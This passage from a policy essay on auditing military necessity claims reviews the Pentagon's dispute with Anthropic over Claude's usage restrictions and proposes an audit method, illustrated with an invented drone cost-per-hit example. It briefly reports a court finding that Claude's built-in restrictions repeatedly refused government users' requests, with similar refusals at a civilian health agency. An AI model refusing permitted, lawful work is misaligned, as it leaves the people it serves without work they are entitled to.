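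One would also expect a six-month phase-out from a customer that relies on a product it distrusts. Trump's statement that "we don't need it" and Hegseth's remark about other suppliers are harder to explain this way. If those suppliers could do the same work, the forces did not need Claude, and Hegseth was wrong to say that they must have unrestricted access to it. If the suppliers couldn't, the ban deprived the forces of a model they needed, the kind of harm Hegseth had warned about in January.

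Hegseth's strongest defense is that the armed forces need a frontier model without supplier restrictions, but not necessarily Claude. That position is coherent, but it would also make buying another model an obvious alternative to labelling Anthropic a security risk.

Government agencies did not all act alike either. In April, news outlets reported that the National Security Agency had begun using Mythos, a newer Anthropic model. Lin treated this as evidence against the government's professed fear of the company. It may also mean that the agency found the model too useful to give up.

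### The best case for each side

The department's best argument is about who decides in a crisis. According to Michael, Anthropic's leaders said in December 2025 that the department would have to call the company in real time to get an exception to a restriction. Nobody should have to make that call during a missile attack. Michael also cited an Anthropic executive who had questioned a contractor about Claude's use in an operation abroad, reportedly the capture of Venezuela's president, Nicolás Maduro. Anthropic suggested that this was a misunderstanding, and Amodei told the department that the company did not object to the use. Thayer (2026), in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling*, argues that a supplier of "mission-critical" AI creates operational uncertainty when it keeps control over lawful uses. There is also a democratic argument for leaving these decisions to the government,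 because voters can replace a president but not a company's chief executive.

The department had more trouble naming a task that the two restrictions prevented. Pentagon spokesman Sean Parnell said in February that the department had "no interest" in mass surveillance of Americans and did not want autonomous weapons that operate without human involvement (Fox News, *US military confirms use of ‘advanced AI tools’ in Iran conflict*). If so, the restrictions blocked little that it wanted to do at the time. The appeals court found that restrictions built into Claude had more than once stopped the model from doing what government users asked (Stanciuc, 2026, *Appeals court upholds Pentagon supply chain risk label on Anthropic*). But the refusals that Lin discusses happened at a civilian health agency using the ordinary commercial version.

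Anthropic's best argument is that a maker knows where its product fails. Amodei wrote that the restrictions came from the company's understanding of how its models behave, and he repeatedly offered to help the department move to another supplier. The restrictions were also only contract terms, since Anthropic could not see how the department used Claude and had no technical way to enforce them. On this view, the department could have bought elsewhere, and the label was unnecessary even if the department was right about the clause.

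Anthropic's case is weakest for later models, because the company calls these limits essential to its purpose and might build them in more firmly. The department's tests would probably reveal an open refusal to do certain tasks, but might miss a subtle change.

Karen Henderson, the dissenting appeals court judge, warned that whoever replaces Anthropic will have to accept the secretary's demands or risk the same label. That risk could speed up contracts, because suppliers now have a strong reason to sign. The department could also miss useful warnings, because a company that doubts its model is fit for a task has a reason to keep quiet.

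### Do necessity claims cause faster adoption?

Much of the adoption that people might credit to the memorandum came before it. By January 2026 the military was in at least its second year of using Claude, the agreement with Anthropic was six months old, and GenAI.mil was open. The department had also demanded "all lawful uses" from Anthropic the previous autumn, so Hegseth turned an existing negotiating position into a general rule. He may well have sped up adoption afterward. GenAI.mil's growth is consistent with such an effect, but also with the ordinary spread of a popular new tool that is free to its users.

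Three civilian agencies, the Treasury, the State Department and the Department of Health and Human Services, also had access to Claude by February 2026, although no one had claimed they would lose a war without it. This suggests that commercial supply explains much of the adoption for office work. An auditor could estimate the rest by comparing usage figures for defence and civilian offices. If use rose from 10 to 60 per cent of staff in defence offices and from 10 to 45 per cent in similar civilian ones (invented figures), the memorandum, or anything else that affected only defence, could account for the extra 15 points.

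Money is another possible cause. Hegseth planned to pay for part of the effort with funds Congress had already provided in its large 2025 budget bill. An office with money to spend by a deadline has a reason to find a need, and companies that lobby for sales have a reason to suggest one, though Anthropic's case shows that suppliers don't always want fewer limits than their customers.

Different documents would support each explanation:

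- If necessity claims drive adoption, contract files and waivers should cite the memorandum, and projects stuck before January should start moving soon after it.
- If budgets drive it, orders should bunch after Congress provides money and before the fiscal year ends on 30 September.
- If lobbying drives it, company proposals, officials' calendars and early drafts of policies should show suppliers asking for a measure before officials called it necessary.
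- If commercial supply drives it, defence and civilian use should rise together after companies release better models or cut their prices.

Trump's ban also created a rough test of whether agencies needed Claude. Several agencies cut it off within hours or days of 27 February, and Lin did not block the ban until 26 March. If their work depended on Claude, some of it should have failed in those four weeks, unless they had an alternative and switched to another model without trouble. The agencies' records of delays, complaints and replacement orders would help to show what happened.

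On current evidence, claims of necessity probably affect the terms of adoption more than whether it happens. They affect which rules officials waive, how long testers get and whether a supplier may set limits. They can also influence judges. According to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*, when the D.C. Circuit refused in April to suspend the label, it weighed the financial harm to one company against the department's need to secure "vital AI technology during an active military conflict". The conflict was real, but the department had not had to show which tasks the technology was vital for.

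## How to carry out an audit of a necessity claim

An outside auditor can ask for a list of the tasks that fail without the technology, something the appeals court did not do. The procedure has seven steps.

1. Fix the claim: record who made it, in what words, on what date and about which system.
2. Restate it as the five premises, for one force, one task and one deadline. If the words fit two tasks, audit them separately.
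3. List the records that should exist if each premise were true.
4. Try to obtain them, and note every refusal and the reason for it.
5. Compare the system with the best alternative, including changes in training or tactics.
6. Grade each premise.
7. State which new facts would change the verdict.

The date of an audit matters because a true claim can become false within months. GAO reported in June 2026 that leading companies reconsider the case for a product at least every six months. An audit of a claim about drones or AI models should also expire after about six months.

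Auditors should write the list in the third step before they start looking, or they will be tempted to count whatever turns up as support. It might look like this:

| Premise | Records that should exist if it is true |
|---|---|
| Threat | Intelligence assessments; dated reports from units of what the enemy did and where |
| Gap | Logs of failed missions, with the cause of each failure |
| Performance | Operational tests or combat logs that count every attempt |
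| Alternatives | Trials of other equipment, training and tactics on the same task, with prices |
| Timing | A forecast of when the danger will arrive, and a delivery schedule that beats it |

Some of this evidence may already be on file. A commander who makes an urgent request, for example, has to explain why changes that require no new equipment would not work. Budget requests do not count, because they show only that officials want the system.

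### Grading the premises

Each premise gets one of four grades:

- Supported: evidence that the auditor could check favours the premise, and some of it comes from people who gain nothing from the purchase.
- Unsupported: the auditor could look where the evidence should be, and found too little.
- Contradicted: the evidence points the other way.
- Untestable from public records: the evidence would be secret if it existed, so an outsider can't tell.

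A single contradicted premise defeats the claim, so an auditor shouldn't average the grades. If no premise is contradicted but at least one is unsupported or untestable, the need is unproven, though it may still be real.

It helps to define the grades precisely in advance. GAO's *Defense Research and Engineering* (2026) checked how well 14 Pentagon technology plans covered topics such as the workforce. It first listed the details a plan might contain. A plan with at least three of them had "detailed information" on the topic, a plan with one or two had "some", and a plan that only named the topic had none. Anyone who repeats the exercise should get much the same answer. But this method measures what a plan mentions, not whether the plan is true, so the grade of "supported" above also includes a rule about sources.

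### A worked example

This example is invented. On 1 March a defence ministry announces that its brigades "must have drones with onboard target recognition by September, because jamming has made radio drones useless". The auditor asks which task the radio drones fail at. Officials reply that one brigade has to hit 100 military supply trucks a month on a drone budget of $200,000, or $2,000 per hit. Strikes on civilian trucks do not count.

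The brigade could use radio drones, recognition drones that find the truck themselves after losing the link, or fibre-optic drones. The cost of a hit is the price of a drone divided by the share of drones that hit:

| Drone | Price | Hit rate | Cost per hit | Hits a month for $200,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Radio, any range | $500 | 20% | $2,500 | 80 |
| Recognition, any range | $1,000 | 60% | $1,667 | 120 |
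| Fibre-optic, up to 20 km | $800 | 50% | $1,600 | 125 |
| Fibre-optic, beyond 20 km | $800 | 10% | $8,000 | 25 |

Radio drones are useful, but they leave the brigade 20 hits short, so the gap is real. Up to 20 kilometres, fibre-optic drones can close it for slightly less money than recognition drones. This contradicts the premise on alternatives, so the claim fails at that range. Beyond 20 kilometres, the fibre usually breaks, and only the recognition drone, of the three types, costs less than $2,000 per hit. On these figures, the brigade needs recognition drones only beyond 20 kilometres.

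The auditor then grades the other premises for long range. Several units have logged the jamming, and the brigade's records show the 20 per cent hit rate. Independent testers flew 400 recognition drones against jammers, and 240 hit. That is too many to be luck if the true hit rate were below 50 per cent. Below that rate, each hit would cost more than $2,000. The brigade is already missing its monthly target, so a delay past September would prolong the failure. All four premises are supported.

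The verdict is still fragile. If the crews learned to destroy the jammer first, or to wait until it was off, and this raised the radio drones' hit rate from 20 to 25 per cent, a hit would cost $2,000. The brigade would then get its 100 hits with the drones it already has, and the need would disappear at every range.

The auditor must find out whether anyone has tried those tactics. If the brigade tried them and still hit only 22 per cent of the time, the verdict stands. If nobody tried them, the premise on alternatives is unsupported even at long range. A trial of 100 flights would be too small to show whether the tactics work, because crews with a true hit rate of 20 per cent would score 25 or more hits by luck about one time in eight. In 400 flights, a month's ordinary flying for this brigade, the same crews would reach 100 hits less than one time in a hundred.

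Other facts would also change the verdict. A cheaper drone that only holds a target chosen by its pilot might be enough. At $600 and a 35 per cent hit rate, it would cost $1,714 per hit. The ministry could also give the brigade another $50,000 a month, which would buy 100 hits with radio drones. The need therefore depends on the budget being truly fixed, and an auditor should ask who set it.

Cost per hit leaves out the number of pilots needed and the harm to civilians. Getting 100 hits takes 400 radio drones at the better rate but only 167 recognition drones, so a brigade with too few pilots might need the recognition drones after all. The calculation also counts a strike on a civilian truck as a wasted $1,000. An auditor should report those strikes separately, because saving money on drones doesn't make up for them.

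### Secrecy, interested sources and missing baselines

Auditors seldom have such complete figures, and they have to decide what a missing record means given how much they can see. Suppose a real gap would leave a log of failed missions nine times in ten, and a claimed gap that doesn't exist would leave one three times in ten. An auditor with full access who started at 50 per cent and found no log should lower the probability that the gap is real to about 13 per cent. An outsider who would see only one in ten of the logs that exist should lower it to just 48 per cent. A lack of public evidence should therefore reduce an outsider's confidence in a secret claim only slightly, but it shouldn't increase it.

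Secrecy is often broader than the danger requires. In a written answer in April 2026, the British defence minister Luke Pollard told Parliament that the ministry had spent over £450 million on drones, more than £300 million of it on research and development, and had received over 8,000 uncrewed systems since July 2024. He refused to break the numbers down by type because an adversary could piece the details together (Parallel Parliament, *Uncrewed Systems*, 2026). Parallel Parliament also reports that another minister gave the same reason in January for not saying how many drones the ministry planned to buy in each year from 2027 to 2029. The worry is fair, but without a breakdown outsiders can't work out even the price of a drone, since the 8,000 could be mostly small quadcopters or include much larger aircraft.

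When the evidence is secret, an auditor can often ask a narrower question. "Did the tests include a fibre-optic drone?" needs only a yes or no, and the answer is of little use to an enemy. Officials can also release a conclusion without the supporting figures, as GAO did with its public verdict on the Tomahawk missile.

Most people who know a weapon well also have an interest in it. The maker wants to sell it, the unit using it wants to keep it, and a campaigner may want to ban it. Their evidence is still useful, but it helps to ask what they would have published if the result had been bad. A company that reports 24 hits would probably have kept quiet about 4, so its figure deserves less weight than the same figure from a unit that has to report every flight. An admission that hurts the speaker, such as a manufacturer conceding that its drone gets lost in rain, deserves more weight. Auditors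 should also check whether two sources got their information from the same place, because a think tank and a newspaper may both have interviewed the same founder.

A missing baseline is harder to deal with, because without it nobody knows whether the new system is an improvement. The best remedy is a trial that includes the old equipment. If that is impossible, an auditor can work out what baseline would make the claim true. In the invented example, recognition drones are cheaper per hit than radio drones only if fewer than 30 per cent of radio drones hit (500 ÷ 1,667). An auditor who couldn't find the true rate could ask pilots whether their own hit rate was above or below 30 per cent.

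### Who can carry out the audit

GAO has a legal right to the US defence department's records within a "reasonable time". If they don't arrive, the head of GAO can send a written demand, and the department then has 20 days to respond. The DoD Inspector General's *Audit of DoD Processes and Procedures for Addressing Information Requests* (2025) suggests that GAO usually gets the information it requests. GAO carried out 741 reviews of the department between October 2021 and August 2024, and named only five in which it had serious trouble getting information.

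But those few cases involved the kind of record that a necessity claim often rests on. The inspector general examined three of them and found that the department took between 10 and 23 months to hand over classified documents and plans for operations. Much of the delay came from confusion. In a review of law-of-war policies, the first official in charge of the request had it for five months without passing it to the office that had to approve it. A second official took another month to work out how to pass it on, and the office then took six months to decide, although the department's rules allowed 21 days. GAO never used its power to send a formal demand in any of the three cases. If an auditor waited ten months for records about a frontier model, the forces might already be using a version several releases newer under Hegseth's 30-day rule.

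GAO's access also has legal limits. Under the U.S. Code, the president or the White House budget director can withhold some records by certifying that their disclosure could seriously impair the government's work, but must explain why. In a 2009 instruction, the Pentagon conceded that GAO might be unable to compel access to foreign intelligence, but told officials not to refuse it "categorically" (FAS's *DoD Should Not “Categorically” Deny GAO Access to Intelligence*). GAO will therefore often find it easier to check whether a weapon works than whether officials have described the threat accurately.

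The Pentagon's inspector general works inside the department and can subpoena outsiders, such as a drone company's engineers. But under the U.S. Code's *Additional provisions with respect to the Inspector General*, the defence secretary can stop an audit that requires access to sensitive operational plans or intelligence. The secretary must determine that this is "necessary to preserve the national security interests of the United States", which is itself a necessity claim. The inspector general must then tell Congress within 30 days, and the secretary must give Congress reasons within another 30. An inspector general is therefore a good choice for auditing a contract or a test, but a risky one for auditing the secretary's own claim about a war plan.

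Legislators can question the officials who made the claim. On 12 August 2026, members of the Senate and House armed services committees sent Hegseth 26 questions about the cuts to the test office, in a letter published by Senator Warren's office (2026). They asked for the analysis behind the cuts and noted that the office was overseeing only 15 of roughly 110 programmes on the rapid "middle tier" pathway. They also wrote that all of the office's unclassified annual reports had disappeared from its website by 31 July, although the law requires a version that needs no protection from disclosure. The letter is hardly neutral, since it calls the cuts a "purge", but readers can easily check whether the reports are on the website. Individual members cannot compel answers, but a committee can issue subpoenas, and Congress as a whole can withhold funding until the answers arrive.

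Britain's National Audit Office (NAO) examines public spending for Parliament. Its head chooses which value-for-money studies to carry out and has rights of access to documents and staff, according to the NAO's *The Comptroller and Auditor General powers* (2016). But under the *National Audit Act 1983*, the NAO may not question the merits of a department's policy objectives. In the invented example, it could ask whether fibre-optic drones would hit the trucks more cheaply, but not whether the army should be attacking trucks at that distance, so it would have to accept the assumption behind all five premises.

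Auditors also can't make much use of a right of access if they don't know there is something to ask about. Airforce Technology reports that the British defence ministry did not brief the NAO on a leak of data about Afghans until the government's "super injunction", a court order whose existence was also secret, ended in 2025. The NAO is now preparing a report on how the ministry buys drones, due in spring 2027 (NAO). The report may include prices and delivery figures that ministers have refused to give Parliament, even if the NAO assumes that drones are needed.

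Parliament has no settled way to examine the most secret spending. In 2026 the chair of its Public Accounts Committee reminded defence officials that the committee had recommended a special committee for sensitive matters more than two years earlier (UK Parliament). In June the government agreed to seek one, but only for nuclear defence (Defence Nuclear Enterprise, 2026). Examining claims about autonomous weapons would require a wider remit or another committee.

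Independent researchers have the least access to records but the most freedom. They can question the task as well as the weapon, interview soldiers who have left the service, and publish within weeks. They should save copies of what they find, since both the Chinese procurement notices and the Pentagon's test reports were once online and have since been removed. They can also help official auditors by restating a claim, listing the missing records and working out which figure would change the verdict. This is much of the preparation for a committee that wants to send GAO to look for those records.

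### Is necessity too strict a standard?

Officials can object that almost nothing an army buys would pass such an audit. Armies buy new boots and lorries because they are better or faster than the old ones, and nobody asks for proof that the army would fail without them.

This is true, but it is a reason to make a weaker claim. An official who says a system is good value has to show only that its benefits exceed its costs. In the worked example, recognition drones cost just $67 more per hit than fibre-optic ones at short range, and a commander who fights in woodland could sensibly prefer the recognition drones. Buying them may therefore be a good decision, even though the ministry was wrong to call them necessary.

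Officials should have to meet the strict standard, showing that the military needs a system, when they claim need to get something that usefulness alone would not justify, such as a contract without competition, a waived test or a supplier's consent to every lawful use. If they only want to buy drones, for example, they can make the ordinary case that the drones would be useful.

### How much proof to demand

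A more serious objection is that a force that waits for proof may lose a war. "There is a cost to inaction," said Tan Dhesi, the chair of the House of Commons Defence Committee, when Britain's October budget put off decisions on defence spending (Defence Committee, *Budget*, 2026). Dhesi is right, and how much proof an auditor demands should depend on how much harm waiting could do.

Let *n* be the chance that the force really needs the system, *R* the cost of refusing a system it needs, and *A* the cost of approving one it doesn't. Approval is the better bet if:

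*n* × *R* > (1 − *n*) × *A*

which is the same as:

*n* > *A* ÷ (*A* + *R*)

Suppose a ministry wants a batch of cheap guidance modules. It would lose $1 million by buying them unnecessarily and $9 million worth of equipment by wrongly refusing them, so it should approve them if the chance of a real need is above 10 per cent. Now suppose it wants a weapon that chooses its own targets. Wrongly approving the weapon could kill civilians and start a crisis, a harm the ministry values at $400 million, while wrongly refusing it would cost $100 million. The ministry should approve the weapon only if the chance of a real need is above 80 per cent. These amounts are invented. Someone who thinks each of the five premises is 80 per cent likely, and so gives the whole argument about a one in three chance of being right, should approve the modules and refuse the weapon.

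Both kinds of error have happened. The US Marines' long wait for bomb-resistant vehicles in Iraq was in effect a wrong refusal. An augmented-reality headset for soldiers is an example of the opposite error. According to GAO, the US Army began the programme in 2018 at an estimated cost of $1.8 billion and received nearly 10,000 headsets, but they did not meet soldiers' needs and are going into storage. The Space Force spent more than 13 years and $7 billion on a new control system for GPS satellites before cancelling it in April 2026. It will improve the existing system instead, an alternative that would have been worth comparing much earlier. The need was real, since some of the satellites' most advanced functions will go unused without the new system, but the programme failed on performance and timing.

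War raises *R*, so it is right to accept weaker evidence in wartime. But *R* covers only the loss that this system would prevent. An official who sets *R* to the whole loss from defeat has to show that this system would decide the outcome of the war, which is a much stronger claim than that the system would help.

Officials can also reduce *A*. GAO found that leading companies hold back their largest investments until they have validated the design of a basic version. The ministry in the example could buy 400 recognition drones for $400,000, use them alongside the radio drones and log every flight. With less at stake, the ministry would need less proof before starting, and the flights would provide more evidence. This works less well for a weapon that might kill the wrong people, because even a small batch could kill them. The ministry could require an operator to confirm each target, or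 use the first batch only where there are no civilians.

Whatever the threshold, the official who makes the claim should have to produce the evidence, because their department holds most of the records. If there are good reasons why some premises can't be tested from public records, the department can show the evidence to GAO or to committee staff with security clearances. If it could do so but refuses, the auditor should treat the premise as unsupported.

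### Do auditors reward caution?

An auditor who wants to avoid blame has a reason to refuse approval. People may blame an auditor for approving a weapon that fails, but they seldom blame one for blocking a weapon that would have worked, because nobody sees it work.

Watchdogs' actual record is better than this suggests. In its June report, GAO criticised the Pentagon for programmes that "fail slow", and pointed out that every month of delay leaves troops with older equipment for longer. The Public Accounts Committee said that the British government's failure to publish its defence investment plan was hampering the modernisation of the armed forces, according to UK Defence Journal. In its August 2026 AI strategy, the NAO promises to support "well-managed AI innovation" as well as to challenge poor value (NAO (2026)). But complaining about delay in general is easier than approving a particular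 weapon that might prove embarrassing, so the objection still has some force.

Auditors can check whether they ask for too much or too little proof by recording their own mistakes. With each verdict they could publish a testable forecast, such as a 70 per cent chance that new tactics will raise the hit rate of radio-controlled drones to 25 per cent by September. They could then check the outcomes and count how many claims they wrongly accepted and how many they wrongly rejected. If four of the ten claims an auditor rejected turned out to describe real needs, and none of the ten it accepted turned out to be false, the auditor is probably asking for too much proof, unless wrongly accepting a claim would have done far more harm than wrongly rejecting one.
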